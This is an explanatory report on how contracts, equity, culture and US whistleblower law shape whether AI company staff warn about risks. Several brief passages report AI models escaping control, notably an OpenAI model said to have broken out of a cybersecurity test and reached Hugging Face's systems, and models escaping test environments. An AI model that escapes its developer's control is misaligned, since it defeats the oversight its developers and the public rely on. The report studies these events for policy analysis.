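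If OpenAI's contracts did contain these terms, they probably broke SEC Rule 21F-17. The rule, which dates from 2011, bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. That includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact.

The SEC can penalize a company for a restrictive contract without showing that it silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for telling witnesses in internal investigations that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no case in which this had stopped a report. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI's agreements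 allegedly included the same term. Fines of this size would make little difference to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but an SEC order would also make its contracts public.

KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release about the case, describes the contracts as illegal, which is an advocate's conclusion rather than a regulator's. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Removing those terms would not address the complaint, because a company can stop banning criticism and still require staff to get its consent before they speak to a regulator.

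In The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to them. The newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had agreed. The answer would have shown whether the alleged consent rule was applied in practice. No penalty or formal finding against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known.

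### What the companies are known to use now

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, though it did not tie them to vested equity. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had concluded that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people raising safety concerns.

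McCandlish said some of the earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether staff could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his had very clearly forbidden him to discuss its existence or its terms, and that Anthropic had since released him. Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's because nobody risked money they had already earned, but like OpenAI's, they barred people from disclosing the agreement itself. Anthropic changed them only after OpenAI's had become a scandal.

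OpenAI now seems to rely on confidentiality, the ground it gave for the three dismissals in October 2026, and it still controls who can sell shares. In October 2025 about 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of equity in a tender offer, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 reached the limit of $30 million each, and the other 525 averaged about $8.3 million. Employees had to hold their shares for two years before they could sell. 金融界 reported that the August 2026 tender offer was also open to former staff, which is consistent with the assurance OpenAI gave in 2024.

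Meta used arbitration to enforce a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. The agreement was part of the severance deal she had signed in 2017. Within days the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book, without deciding whether its claims were true. Her publisher was not a party to the agreement and kept selling the book. The memoir was mainly about Meta's conduct in politics and abroad, not the risks of AI, but a similar agreement could cover a safety researcher.

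Less is publicly known about the terms that Google DeepMind and xAI use. Google stopped requiring its employees to arbitrate disputes in 2019, after staff protests. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind used noncompete agreements to keep some staff in Britain from working for a competitor for up to a year, on full pay. These agreements don't restrict what people say, but someone who is still being paid has a reason to wait before criticising the company. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken trade secrets before accepting a job at OpenAI. The case shows that xAI will go to court over confidential information, but not whether its exit agreements ban criticism.

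### What speaking out might cost one employee

Suppose the researcher from the earlier example has left her company without getting the safeguards repaired. She has $4 million of vested equity that she can't yet sell, and is deciding whether to say publicly that the company tests too little. The figures are invented.

She would give $1 million to be certain that the company repaired the safeguards, and she thinks speaking out would raise the chance of a repair by 10 percentage points. The expected good from speaking is therefore worth $100,000 to her. She then considers three costs:

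- She sees a 5 per cent chance that the company will cancel her equity or stop her selling it, an expected loss of $200,000.
- She sees a 20 per cent chance that other employers will avoid her, at a cost of $150,000 in lost pay, which comes to $30,000.
- She sees a 10 per cent chance of a legal dispute costing $200,000, which comes to $20,000.

Speaking out would cost her an expected $250,000 in total, so she stays quiet. Without the threat to her equity, it would cost $50,000 and she would speak. After her career and legal costs, $50,000 of the expected good remains to outweigh the risk to her shares. If her shares are worth $4 million, any chance above 1.25 per cent of losing them is enough to silence her. For someone with $8.3 million, the average for those who sold below the limit in OpenAI's 2025 tender offer, the threshold is about 0.6 per cent. As long as she can't be sure her shares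 are safe, the company can therefore silence her without ever cancelling anyone's equity.

Most people would find losing $4 million more than 20 times as bad as losing $200,000 if the $4 million were nearly all they had, so the calculation understates how much the risk would matter to them. Economists often assume that every halving of a person's wealth hurts equally, which they call logarithmic utility. Under that assumption, if the equity is 85 per cent of her wealth, as Kokotajlo's was, she would pay up to about $426,000 to remove the 5 per cent risk, more than twice the expected loss.

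An IPO changes what an employee risks by speaking out, because she no longer needs the company's permission to find a buyer for her shares. The change is gradual because staff usually agree before an IPO to a lock-up, a period afterwards in which they may not sell. Even without a lock-up, some shares that staff receive as pay can't be sold until 90 days after the date of the prospectus, according to Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale*. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading. The company's filing gave later dates for more of its restricted shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

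| Her situation | Chance of loss × equity at risk | Total with career and legal costs | Does she speak? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company is private and threatens her equity | 5% × $4.0 million = $200,000 | $250,000 | No |
| First day of trading, after selling 10% | 5% × $3.6 million = $180,000 | $230,000 | No |
| After the lock-up, with everything sold | none | $50,000 | Yes |
| Company is private but has credibly given up the threat | 0.5% × $4.0 million = $20,000 | $70,000 | Yes |

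In the third row, where an IPO is six months away, she can protect $4 million by staying silent until she has sold her shares, but by then the company may have released the model. OpenAI's staff may have to wait longer. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told them in August 2026 that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

An employee who sells her shares before speaking out may be committing insider trading if she knows about an undisclosed flaw serious enough to affect the share price. She is safer if she sells after the company has disclosed the flaw, or if her warning is an opinion based on public facts.

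An employee who stays at the company has less to gain from an IPO. Suppose the researcher had stayed and had another $2 million of equity still to vest. A 10 per cent chance of dismissal would then mean an expected loss of up to $200,000, as much as the old threat to her vested shares, though a new employer might make up part of it. The company needs no special clause for this, because employees normally forfeit unvested equity when they leave.

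Some people speak out even when they have a lot at stake. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares, a "huge proportion" of his net worth, that he could not sell until after an IPO and lock-up. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the next day he told former colleagues on X to sell when they could, saying the leading AI companies were overvalued. His criticism was about finance, not safety, but he would have lost money if investors had believed him. Jacob Coxon spoke out about Anthropic about ten weeks before its IPO. Neither man is known to have faced a threat like the one in OpenAI's old exit papers, so their cases resemble the last row of the table more than the first.

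### Limits in US law

Several US laws restrict these contracts, but each covers only some kinds of speech. Rule 21F-17 protects reports to the SEC about possible securities law violations, but not interviews with journalists. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The researcher could take her attack prompts to an official on those terms, but she could not post them online.

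California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, goes further. Since 2022 its Silenced No More Act has barred employers from using separation agreements to stop people discussing conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. An employer must also tell a departing employee that she may consult a lawyer, and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have included five business days, so the company might have met this requirement despite the pressure that Piper documented.

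Californian employers can't make staff sign away legal claims in order to receive wages they are already owed. Courts have not always treated shares as wages, so it is unclear whether this rule protects vested equity. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, bars large developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to some people inside the company. It doesn't give those staff a general right to tell the public.

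A Michigan hospital offered eleven dismissed workers severance if they agreed to keep the terms confidential and not to disparage it. In February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to act together over their conditions, held in *McLaren Macomb* that offering such broad terms was unlawful even if nobody signed. The Board's top lawyer then issued guidance that applied the ruling widely. The lawyer's acting successor withdrew the guidance in February 2025, which made enforcement less likely but didn't overturn the decision.

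The decision gives AI researchers only limited help. Federal labour law excludes supervisors and managers, many of whom are among the people best placed to see a company's risks. The law protects speech connected with working conditions, so a complaint that managers punish staff for reporting flaws would probably qualify, but a warning that the next model could help criminals might not. A court could well enforce a researcher's promise never to criticise how her company tests its models, if she made it in return for six months' pay and remained free to report unlawful conduct.

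## How often staff stay silent when no contract stops them

An employee can be legally free to raise a concern and still say nothing. She may fear for her reputation, doubt anyone will listen, or wrongly believe none of her colleagues agree with her. This silence is hard to measure because, unlike OpenAI's exit agreements, it leaves no document behind.

### How silence spreads through an organisation

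The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Loyalty makes them stay longer and try complaining first. He also noted that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. If the most worried safety researchers resign from an AI company, staff may raise fewer objections in meetings even though its models are no safer.

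Many unhappy people neither leave nor complain. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, who study management, explained in 2000 how a whole workforce can fall silent. Managers who dislike criticism dismiss it or resent the person who offers it. Staff hear what happened to colleagues who spoke up and come to share the belief that raising problems is dangerous or useless. New recruits pick up this belief without testing it. Some signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise said they feared retaliation "given the history of such cases across the industry". OpenAI's dismissal of three outspoken employees in October 2026 could make their former colleagues more cautious, even if the company's account is true.

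Silence also misleads people about what their colleagues think. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most of a group privately doubts something, but each member hears no objections and concludes that she is alone. A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how much can depend on one person. Suppose seven people in a meeting think an AI model's safeguards are weak. One will object whatever the others do, another will object once one person has, another once two have, and so on, until all seven have objected. But if the first person has just seen a colleague fired and decides to wait for someone else to speak, nobody objects, and the manager sees no sign that anyone is worried.

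An open letter can correct this false impression by showing staff how many others agree. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

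### The Movchan survey

In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, published a survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. According to Mousicos, 54 per cent said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity or vesting. If those two percentages cover only the people who had stayed quiet, they equal about 34 and 33 per cent of all respondents.

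The 82 per cent figure covers more than safety, because the question included any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern. An engineer who thought a sales presentation exaggerated what a product could do would count. Such concerns may be common, since nearly a quarter of respondents said their company overstated its AI's capabilities. The question also set no time limit, so a single meeting in a ten-year career would count. And it was about meetings inside the company, so the figure doesn't measure how many people have decided against speaking out in public.

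The figure also depends on who answered, since an "AI worker" might be a researcher at Anthropic or someone who builds chatbots for a bank. Nobody can apply it to the leading developers without knowing how many people took part, how the agency found them and where they worked. And a marketing agency gets more publicity from a high number than a low one. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people who work with AI hold back because they fear for their careers, but it can't establish that four in five do.

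Even if the 82 per cent figure is accurate, it might not be unusual. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, who were not chosen for any connection with AI. About 85 per cent had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and their most common reason was fear of being seen in a bad light. That sample was small too, but the result suggests that much of the silence Movchan found comes from having a boss, and would exist in an industry without large share awards.

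Some people say nothing about catastrophe because they aren't worried about it. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which nearly 4,000 AI researchers described their concerns in their own words. Most wrote about everyday problems with how people use AI. Malicious use came up in 10.6 per cent of the answers. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the first survey, because AI Impacts asked for a probability, and someone can answer 5 per cent without ever raising the subject herself. Neither survey was limited to staff at the leading companies.

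### Getting permission to talk to the press

In 2025 safety researchers at several AI companies argued publicly about whether to call for a halt to the race to build superhuman AI. Some described how their employers control contact with the press.

A researcher at Google DeepMind believed that large companies generally allow interviews only by staff they trust not to say anything that would make an alarming headline. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast before its release, and the host has a reason to agree because he will want to interview other employees later. Researchers can make a frightening point sound duller by using jargon, such as "self-exfiltration" for a model escaping from its data centre.

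He thought that an employee who said something too alarming would probably lose permission to give interviews, and would risk dismissal only if she kept giving them after the company told her to stop. Posting an alarming opinion on social media was much less serious than giving an unapproved interview. He found these rules normal for a large company. Communications staff are employed to prevent bad publicity, and nobody has asked them to weigh it against the public's interest in hearing about a danger. Senior people could weigh the two, but they are busy, and junior staff need a good reason to interrupt them.

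The Google DeepMind researcher was more concerned about losing influence inside the company. If safety researchers embarrassed it, senior managers might see them as troublemakers and stop taking their advice. This is a real trade-off, because a researcher who persuades her company to use a safer training method may do more good than one who gives a frank interview. His opponents replied that this arrangement harms the public. Politicians who hear safety researchers talk cheerfully about technical progress may conclude that the experts aren't alarmed. He partly conceded this, and advised audiences to assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back.

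Other accounts differed by company. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, stronger at OpenAI. In hindsight, he often couldn't identify anything specific that had been worth fearing. At one point he hardly minded whether he stayed at OpenAI, yet he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him. An Anthropic employee regularly told colleagues that the world was developing AI recklessly and faced few social consequences, but did not expect the same elsewhere. These accounts came from volunteers describing the rules as they understood them, and people too frightened to join a public argument would not have taken part.

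### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 by September. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

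So many signatures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI staff are generally too afraid to mention risk. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a copy of the first day's list, on which 867 people gave their names and 267 did not. Hundreds of the named signatories were from OpenAI, whereas all four people who signed the 2024 letter while working at OpenAI withheld their names.

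But the two letters asked for very different things. In 2024 the signatories criticised their employers' conduct. The 2026 statement did not ask any company to slow down, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It was also in line with company policy. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, signed it, so Anthropic staff who signed were agreeing with him.

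Some signatories took a bigger risk in the comments they left on the letter's website. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company "is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that the industry was trying to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had attacked the 2024 letter for damaging trust, signed this one, though he hoped any new controls would not be excessive.

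It is harder to explain why 267 people withheld their names, since their employers had little reason to punish them. Some may have signed before they knew their company would endorse the statement. Others may have worried less about their own managers than about online abuse or a future employer finding their name.

AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn, in a tally that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

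| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

About 96 per cent of these employees had not signed by that evening. They may have disagreed, been on holiday, never seen the statement or been afraid. In the Movchan survey 72 per cent of respondents said they would support a pause in AI capabilities, a much stronger measure. Ticking a box in a survey takes less effort and commitment than signing a public letter, and Movchan may have questioned very different people, so the gap between that 72 per cent and the 4 per cent who signed is not a reliable measure of fear.

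The statement may also understate what its signatories believed. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the AI race, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. Thezvi agreed that the wording was mild but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. The signatories therefore included both people who thought extinction likely and people who only wanted a contingency plan.

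All three employees OpenAI dismissed in October had signed under their own names. This is unlikely to be why they were dismissed, since OpenAI had endorsed the statement and hundreds of their colleagues had also signed it. The list also contains some evidence against blacklisting. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the 2024 letter after leaving OpenAI, appear on it as Anthropic employees, as does Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI when he resigned. Speaking out evidently did not end their careers in the industry, although a competitor has its own reasons to welcome OpenAI's critics. Their experience is weaker evidence of what would happen to someone who criticised every company at once.

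### One resignation, and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon did criticise more than one company when he resigned from Anthropic. He had signed the July statement while working there, and he announced his resignation on social media on 7 September. He had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build the technology first because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions.

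In Hirschman's terms, Coxon tried voice before exit, then used his exit to draw more attention to his concerns. Two colleagues supported him publicly without leaving. Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate of the risk of extinction and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI models, said he was speaking for himself. He wrote that companies keep building AI partly because of commercial pressure, and that researchers have no reliable way to align it.

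Hubinger and Marks criticised their employer's readiness two months before its IPO, so their posts are better evidence of free speech at Anthropic than a signature on a letter that the company supported. Neither man is publicly known to have been punished. Hubinger posted again later in September, and in late November Mills still described him as Anthropic's alignment lead. However, both are senior specialists at a company that presents itself as unusually open about risk. Their colleagues may conclude that frankness is safe in general, or only for people whom Anthropic would struggle to replace.

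More than two dozen people talked to Mills for her Axios report of 24 November about unreleased models. Employees of several leading developers told her that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. These employees did not stay completely silent, but none of them let her print their names with such criticism, which is evidence of fear or caution. They were also describing confidential tests, so they had good reason to hide their identities even from a tolerant employer. Nobody has publicly reported any consequences for them, but outsiders would struggle to trace a dismissal to a secret interview.

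### Who speaks, and who doesn't

| Group | Examples from 2026 | What limits or increases the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders and executives | Amodei and four co-founders of Anthropic signed the July statement | Few people can dismiss them, and they can present a warning as company policy |
| Senior researchers | Hubinger and Marks | Other companies want their skills, but they have unvested equity to lose |
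| Junior staff | Recruiters and sales staff also signed the July statement | They are easier to replace and less well known to other employers |
| People leaving | Coxon | They no longer fear dismissal, but may still fear for their reputation |
| Contractors | Few public examples | A company can stop giving them work without dismissing them |
| Visa holders | Seldom identifiable, because few people announce their immigration status | Losing the job can mean leaving the country |

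Famous people are over-represented among those who speak. On the July list, well over 4 per cent of the industry's biggest names had signed, and thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on them. Senior people may also have more to say. Marks wrote that among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, fear is at most part of the reason junior staff are quieter. The anonymous signatories gave their employers but not their job titles, so nobody can tell whether juniors were more likely to hide their names.

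Contractors are almost absent from the debate. The July statement was for company employees, and the best-known exception, Ben Buchanan, a consultant to Anthropic, had been a White House adviser on AI. He had little in common with the people who label data and rate chatbots' answers for an hourly wage. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers American workers of that kind, including their low pay, unclear performance measures and loss of access to work. These workers may see dangerous answers before any salaried researcher does, but a worker who can lose her income when a manager closes her account will be careful even without a non-disparagement clause.

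A foreign employee who is dismissed can lose the right to stay in the country as well as a salary. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common US permit for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, obtain another status or leave. A well-known researcher could probably find a sponsor in that time, but a recent graduate might not. Some foreign staff speak out anyway. Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentioned in his comment on the July statement that he was a foreign national, though he didn't say what kind of permit he had.

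### Why counting warnings cannot measure silence

The number of public warnings depends on both how many employees are worried and what share of them speak, so people outside the companies can't tell from the number of warnings alone how many stay silent. Fifty warnings could come from 100 worried employees if half of them speak, leaving 50 silent, or from 5,000 if 1 per cent speak, leaving 4,950 silent.

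Changes over time and differences between companies are just as ambiguous. Insiders spoke out far more often in 2026 than in 2024. They may have become more worried after models escaped from their test environments, or less afraid to speak because their chief executives were saying similar things. Anthropic's staff signed the July statement at three times the rate of OpenAI's, which could mean that they were more worried, that they felt safer, or that the organisers knew more people there.

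Staff sometimes give no public warning because the problem was fixed internally. If a researcher reports weak safeguards to her manager and he fixes them, she has no reason to go to the press. Outsiders can't distinguish her silence from that of a colleague who was afraid to speak.

Estimating how often staff withhold warnings requires surveying a random sample of staff at named companies. Frightened people may lie even in an anonymous survey, but a list experiment gives them more protection. Half of the sample receives four harmless statements, such as "I have changed teams this year", and each person reports only how many are true. The other half receives the same four plus "I kept a safety concern to myself because I feared the consequences". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, the difference of 0.4 suggests that about 40 per cent kept a concern to themselves out of fear, and usually nobody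 can tell which individuals did. This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each half, it could easily be 12 percentage points too high or too low. A company would also have to let an outsider contact a thousand of its staff.

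## Which warnings whistleblower law protects

A law against retaliation can make reporting a danger safer only if it covers that kind of report. Most US whistleblower laws for private companies cover reports that someone has broken a law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking one. An employee who reports that her company cheats on its taxes usually has better protection than one who reports that its next model could escape human control.

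*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates a gap in whistleblower protection with an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had seen the danger beforehand and told a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if no one has broken the law, but it protects only federal employees.

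### What makes a disclosure protected

Whistleblower laws set conditions on who reports, what they report, whom they tell and what they believe. A researcher who reports weak safeguards usually has no protection if she fails to meet even one of these conditions.

To be protected, a whistleblower must belong to a group the law covers. Many laws cover employees but not contractors, and few cover outside experts who test a model for its developer. Her report must also be about a subject the law covers, which may be any illegal act, only fraud against investors, or a serious danger, depending on the law. She must make the report to someone the law names, which usually means a government agency or a person in the company who can investigate, and rarely a journalist.

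A whistleblower's belief has to be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be correct. An employee who tested the safeguards herself and kept the results can be wrong about them and still be protected. A colleague who heard about the test over lunch and reported it as fact might lose his protection.

The usual remedies for retaliation are reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs. To get them, an employee has to show that the report led to the punishment, which can be difficult. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

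Several laws therefore split the burden of proof. The employee only has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway.

### Securities law, and what changes when a company lists its shares

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. According to the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Lawson v. FMR*, Enron's outside lawyers had advised the company that the law generally did not forbid its efforts to "quiet" whistleblowers.

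The act bars companies from retaliating against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or another fraud against shareholders. She may tell a federal agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the ban covers companies that have registered a class of securities or must file regular reports with the SEC, and any subsidiary whose figures appear in their consolidated accounts.

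In 2010, Congress amended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to protect whistleblowers at public companies' subsidiaries. Before then, the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). The change matters to AI staff because Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI to SpaceX. However, US courts have generally refused to apply Sarbanes-Oxley to people who work abroad, so it probably doesn't protect DeepMind's staff in London.

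Anthropic's staff gained this protection in November 2026, when the company's IPO registration took effect, and xAI's staff presumably gained it with SpaceX's listing in June. The law's wording also seems to cover a listed company that punishes someone for a report she made before the listing, though no court is known to have decided this for an AI company. OpenAI's staff don't have the protection yet, because the confidential draft registration reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) doesn't make the company publicly traded.

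When a company is publicly listed, securities law protects a report of danger only if the danger conflicts with something the company told investors. For example, a prospectus might warn that safeguards could fail when executives already know they have failed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for telling them that its risks had not materially changed, even though it had found a privacy flaw in Google+, its social network. An employee who reasonably believed that a similar omission about an AI model misled investors could report it as a possible fraud, but many researchers have never read their employer's filings.

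An employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can usually take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial. Her employer can't force her into private arbitration. In 2024, the Supreme Court made these cases easier to win by holding in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that an employee doesn't have to prove her employer meant to retaliate.

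The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has stronger remedies but protects fewer people. It defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a breach of securities law. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2018, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, that an employee who tells only her manager doesn't qualify. An employee who does qualify can go straight to court, has up to six years to sue in most cases, can recover double her lost pay, and may also earn a reward.

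Dodd-Frank applies to any employer, public or private. It therefore already protects an OpenAI researcher who tells the SEC that the company misled investors in a private funding round, and Rule 21F-17 bars the company from using a contract to stop her from reporting. If she tells only her supervisor, Dodd-Frank doesn't protect her, and neither does Sarbanes-Oxley until OpenAI goes public.

### California's general law, and trade secrets

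Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a federal or state statute, or a federal, state or local rule, and who reports it to a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate. The protection applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", according to the text on FindLaw. This matters a great deal to safety staff, because a company could otherwise argue that a tester who reports a failed test is only doing her job and so isn't protected.

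The section also protects people who refuse to take part in an illegal act, and it bars employers from punishing an employee for a family member's report. The family rule matters around San Francisco, where couples who both work in AI are common. But a warning about a danger that breaks no law gets no protection, however serious the danger.

The civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.002 per cent of the year's total. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this penalty meagre, but notes that an employee who sues can also claim damages, which could cost the company much more.

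Trade secrets complicate a report to the authorities. Section 1102.5 doesn't stop an employer from acting against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects some of these employees by granting immunity for confidential reports to officials and lawyers. A U.S. Code provision also lets an employee who sues over retaliation give the secret to her lawyer and use it in court if she files the documents under seal.

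The immunity doesn't stop a company from firing the researcher for handing her attack prompts to an official. It also covers only trade secret law, so the company might still sue her for breaking her non-disclosure agreement, and a court would have to decide whether that claim could succeed. If she thinks the model is dangerous but doesn't suspect a violation, she doesn't have the immunity.

### SB 53 and the meaning of catastrophic risk

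SB 53 partly closed the gap in California by protecting some reports of danger that involve no illegality. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. The number has probably grown since, but an employee may not know whether her company has passed the threshold.

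Under the retaliation section, which FindLaw reproduces, a "covered employee" may report either of two things:

- The developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken SB 53's own rules, for example by not following its published safety plan.

A covered employee may warn California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. Warning the public isn't protected, even when the danger is imminent.

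A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the definitions on FindLaw. LawAI sees two plausible readings. The broad one includes anyone who works on information security, because stealing a model's weights can count as a critical safety incident. The narrow one might include only the team that handles catastrophic risk. Until a court decides, an engineer who notices a danger outside her own job can't be sure she qualifies. She can fall back on section 1102.5, which covers all employees, if she reports a breach of SB 53, but not if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

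A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

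The researcher's discovery isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53 because a human would direct the cyberattack that her model helped with, even if the attack could shut down every hospital in a state. The law would protect her if the model might launch the same attack by itself and cause enough damage. She could also report the company if it had broken a promise in its published safety plan or made a false statement about catastrophic risk.

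The numerical thresholds are also hard to apply. Nobody can say with confidence whether a flaw in an AI model would injure 40 people or 4,000, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage reports. Hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened at different times and in different ways, because they wouldn't come from one incident. The Hugging Face break-in involved a model escaping control, but an employee who foresaw it would have been protected only if they also had reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

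Some earlier versions of California's AI safety bill were broader. Lawmakers removed contractors from its whistleblower protections before it passed, according to a California Assembly analysis. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of flaws, so contractors may be the first to find a danger. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one advocate who had wanted fairly broad protections complained that lawmakers had "winnowed" them down to certain staff and certain threats.

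SB 53 is stronger than that title suggests for the people and subjects it covers. It splits the burden of proof in the employee's favour and lets her recover her lawyers' fees. A court can order the company to stop retaliating before the trial, and in deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff. The order stays in force during an appeal. Unlike section 1102.5, the new section has no exception for trade secrets, so a covered employee has a better argument for giving confidential test results to the Attorney General.

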